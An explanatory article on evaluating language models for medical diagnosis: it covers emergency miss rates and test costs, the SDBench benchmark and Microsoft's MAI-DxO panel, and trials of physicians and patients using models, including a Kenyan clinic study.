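All ten models missed a worrying share of the emergencies. The model with the best mean score had only the third-fewest dangerous misses, and Wu and colleagues conclude that a mean score alone would hide which models are safe. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak, because the two rankings are similar (rank correlation 0.88) and the top model missed 42 emergencies to the runner-up's 34, a difference that could be chance. But a hospital choosing between those two models would want to know about the difference, and the mean score doesn't show it.

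Some of the dangerous misses may be less dangerous than the name suggests, because the rubric gives a 2 to a wrong diagnosis that would lead to similar emergency care, and a 2 counts as a miss. Like recall, the measure also ignores false alarms, so it is best read alongside the mean score.

The models' mistakes often began with the tests they ordered. A heart attack releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors repeat the test because the level can take hours to rise. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available troponin results. Models also missed embolisms and aortic dissections because they stopped looking once a heart attack seemed unlikely, and never ordered the CT scan that would have shown them.

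Apart from Qwen3.8-27B, the models' costs varied less than one might expect. Qwen3.8-27B's typical bill was less than a third of any other model's, and it also had the highest score, so ordering more tests didn't guarantee a better diagnosis. These costs are rough, partly because a model that orders a sensible test the real doctors never ordered is charged for it but gets no result. The costs also exclude the radiation from a scan and the hours a patient spends waiting.

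Wu and colleagues gave the same task to four emergency physicians in China. Removing low-quality answers, such as those completed in under 30 seconds, left 307 cases. The physicians scored 2.70 on average, missed 33.6% of the emergencies and spent $613 on a typical case. On the same cases, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 3.41, missed 24.8% and spent $105. Of the nine models compared, five missed fewer emergencies than the physicians and four missed more.

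These results are poor evidence that the best models are safer than emergency physicians. The physicians read machine-translated records from an American hospital and wrote their answers in Chinese. Each physician also worked on different cases, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, a wider range than the models'. The researchers attribute the high costs partly to defensive medicine in China, where doctors tend to order more tests before deciding. They describe the results as a first step and plan a larger study in which physicians at several hospitals will work in their own language.

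### Adding up the cost of tests: SDBench

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) also scores accuracy and cost together. Its test, SDBench, turns 304 NEJM conference cases into simulated encounters. The player, a model or a physician, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because an earlier version answered "Not Available" and so revealed that the player was pursuing the wrong diagnosis.

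Each visit to the doctor costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system. The Microsoft researchers also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays five members of a panel. One member keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and a fifth checks the panel's work.

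| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost. Putting o3 into the panel without a budget raised its accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, but cut the cost by 40%. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, ordered a test to confirm it, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

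The comparison with physicians is much less convincing. The 21 physicians were all generalists, although hospitals would normally send many of these patients to specialists. They worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. The researchers asked them not to use search engines or other online sources, partly because they might have found the published answers there. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that this took away resources doctors rely on every day, such as textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 physicians are too few to support broad conclusions. Fortune (2025) points out that the test included only complex cases and no everyday ones.

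### The peer-reviewed version

The version that appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 addresses some of these objections. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the NEJM cases. Physicians solved 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. The researchers also added a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO reached 81% on the NEJM cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

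Letting the physicians look things up raised their accuracy from 22% to 36% and cut the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. At 83%, the system was then 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians, down from almost four times. The claim Revell reported, that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, uses this fairer comparison. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors still weren't specialists working together, as they often would on cases this hard.

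Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the study's data suggest much of the improvement in accuracy comes from stronger underlying models rather than from the panel. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The encounters in both versions were simulations. In the 2025 version, the Gatekeeper answered questions promptly and in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. The simulated patients also didn't get sicker while waiting for results. None of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a serious illness in someone who didn't have one, which they would need to know to calculate its net benefit.

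Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. This will be a better test of accuracy, but comparing assessments can't show whether patients would recover faster if doctors used the system.

### When doctors use a model

Most hospitals would want a doctor to make the final decision, so the relevant figure is the accuracy of the doctor and the model together. The model's own score doesn't determine this. Suppose a doctor and a model diagnose the same 100 patients:

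| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only the model right | 20 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

The same model can raise or lower a doctor's accuracy, depending on when the doctor follows it. Suppose the doctor alone is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. If the doctor always picks the better answer, they are right 90% of the time together. If the doctor picks at random when they disagree, they are right 75% of the time. If the doctor switches to the model's answer only when the model is wrong, the result is 60%, which is worse than either alone.

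A model can give good answers without reliably improving those of the doctors who use it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports an early randomized trial in which 50 US physicians worked through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

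Part of the gap may come from how people used the model. The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when they tested it alone, while the physicians received no training in prompting. The physicians may also have ignored suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. In Google's 2023 study of NEJM cases, described earlier, the model alone also did better than the clinicians using it.

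Later results were more favorable. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested 92 physicians on decisions about what to do next for a patient, such as which treatment to start. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of the improvement. The model in both trials is now several generations old, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of these effects, but the reason for testing doctors and models together still applies.

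In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases of rare disease on their own. Later the same day, they reviewed the cases again with a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. The researchers warned them that the suggestions might be wrong. This design shows whether physicians change their answers after seeing the model's, but it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of thinking about a case twice.

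A comparison group shows how much clinicians improve without the model. In Google's study, clinicians who took a second look with ordinary search tools also improved. Without that group, the researchers might have credited the model with all of the improvement among the clinicians who used it.

### When patients use a model

Members of the public have a harder task than doctors because they may not know which symptoms matter or whether an answer makes sense. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about a medical situation, then had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home.

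| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than those who used their normal methods. Some model users left important details out of their messages, so the model had less information than when the researchers gave it the full case. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person didn't include it in their answer.

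This is one of the clearest examples of an accurate model failing to help its users. The 60-point gap arose in the conversation, which the 94.9% score didn't cover, so the score alone would suggest that the models were almost ready for the public. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't solve the problem either, because the simulated patients did better than real people.

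These participants were imagining an illness, though. Someone with real chest pain might describe it in more detail, or be too frightened to read the reply properly. The models are also old. Newer ones may ask for missing information more effectively, but testing them on full case descriptions wouldn't show whether they do.

### Evidence from real patients

Studies that use real patients' records come closer to ordinary care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. This is strong evidence that a model can give a useful second opinion, especially early on, when doctors know little about the patient. However, epocrates recommends using such models to supplement a doctor's judgment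 until researchers have tested them during actual patient care.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an OpenAI-based assistant across 39,849 patient visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The assistant checked the clinician's notes in the background and showed a warning when it found a possible mistake. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

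This is a good result for the model, and it covers more of the steps that lead to better health than an accuracy score does, since clinicians saw the warnings and changed some of their decisions. But the reviewers judged errors from the written notes, so some of the improvement could come from better notes rather than better care. Patients' own reports of how they felt afterward showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

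That doesn't prove that the assistant had no effect on health. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, and a few prevented mistakes are hard to detect among thousands of recoveries. Suppose 2% of patients with some condition die and a model could reduce this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, 300 cases are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

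### Deciding which systems to test on patients

Researchers can use automated scores to decide which models to test in such a large trial. A doctor can't act on a diagnosis the model never gives, so a model that misses 45% of emergencies in old records is a poor candidate for an emergency department. Researchers can measure that miss rate in days without putting anyone at risk.

Ranking models by accuracy alone could still eliminate a useful one. A model that is right 60% of the time might help doctors who are right 70% of the time if it often recognizes diseases they miss. Another model might be right 80% of the time but get only a few cases right beyond those the doctors already do. Researchers should therefore count the cases that only the model gets right and the cases that only the doctor gets right, as in the table of 100 patients above.

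A hospital can then run the most promising model on its own incoming patients without showing the answers to doctors. It can count the model's true and false positives among these patients and calculate net benefit at the threshold its doctors prefer. If scanning everyone or scanning nobody has a higher net benefit, there is little reason to trial the model for that decision.

Automated scores remain useful after a trial. If a company updates a model that has already helped patients, the hospital can test the new version on the same cases before switching. A sharp rise in dangerous misses would be a good reason to keep the old version, even if the new one had a higher average score.
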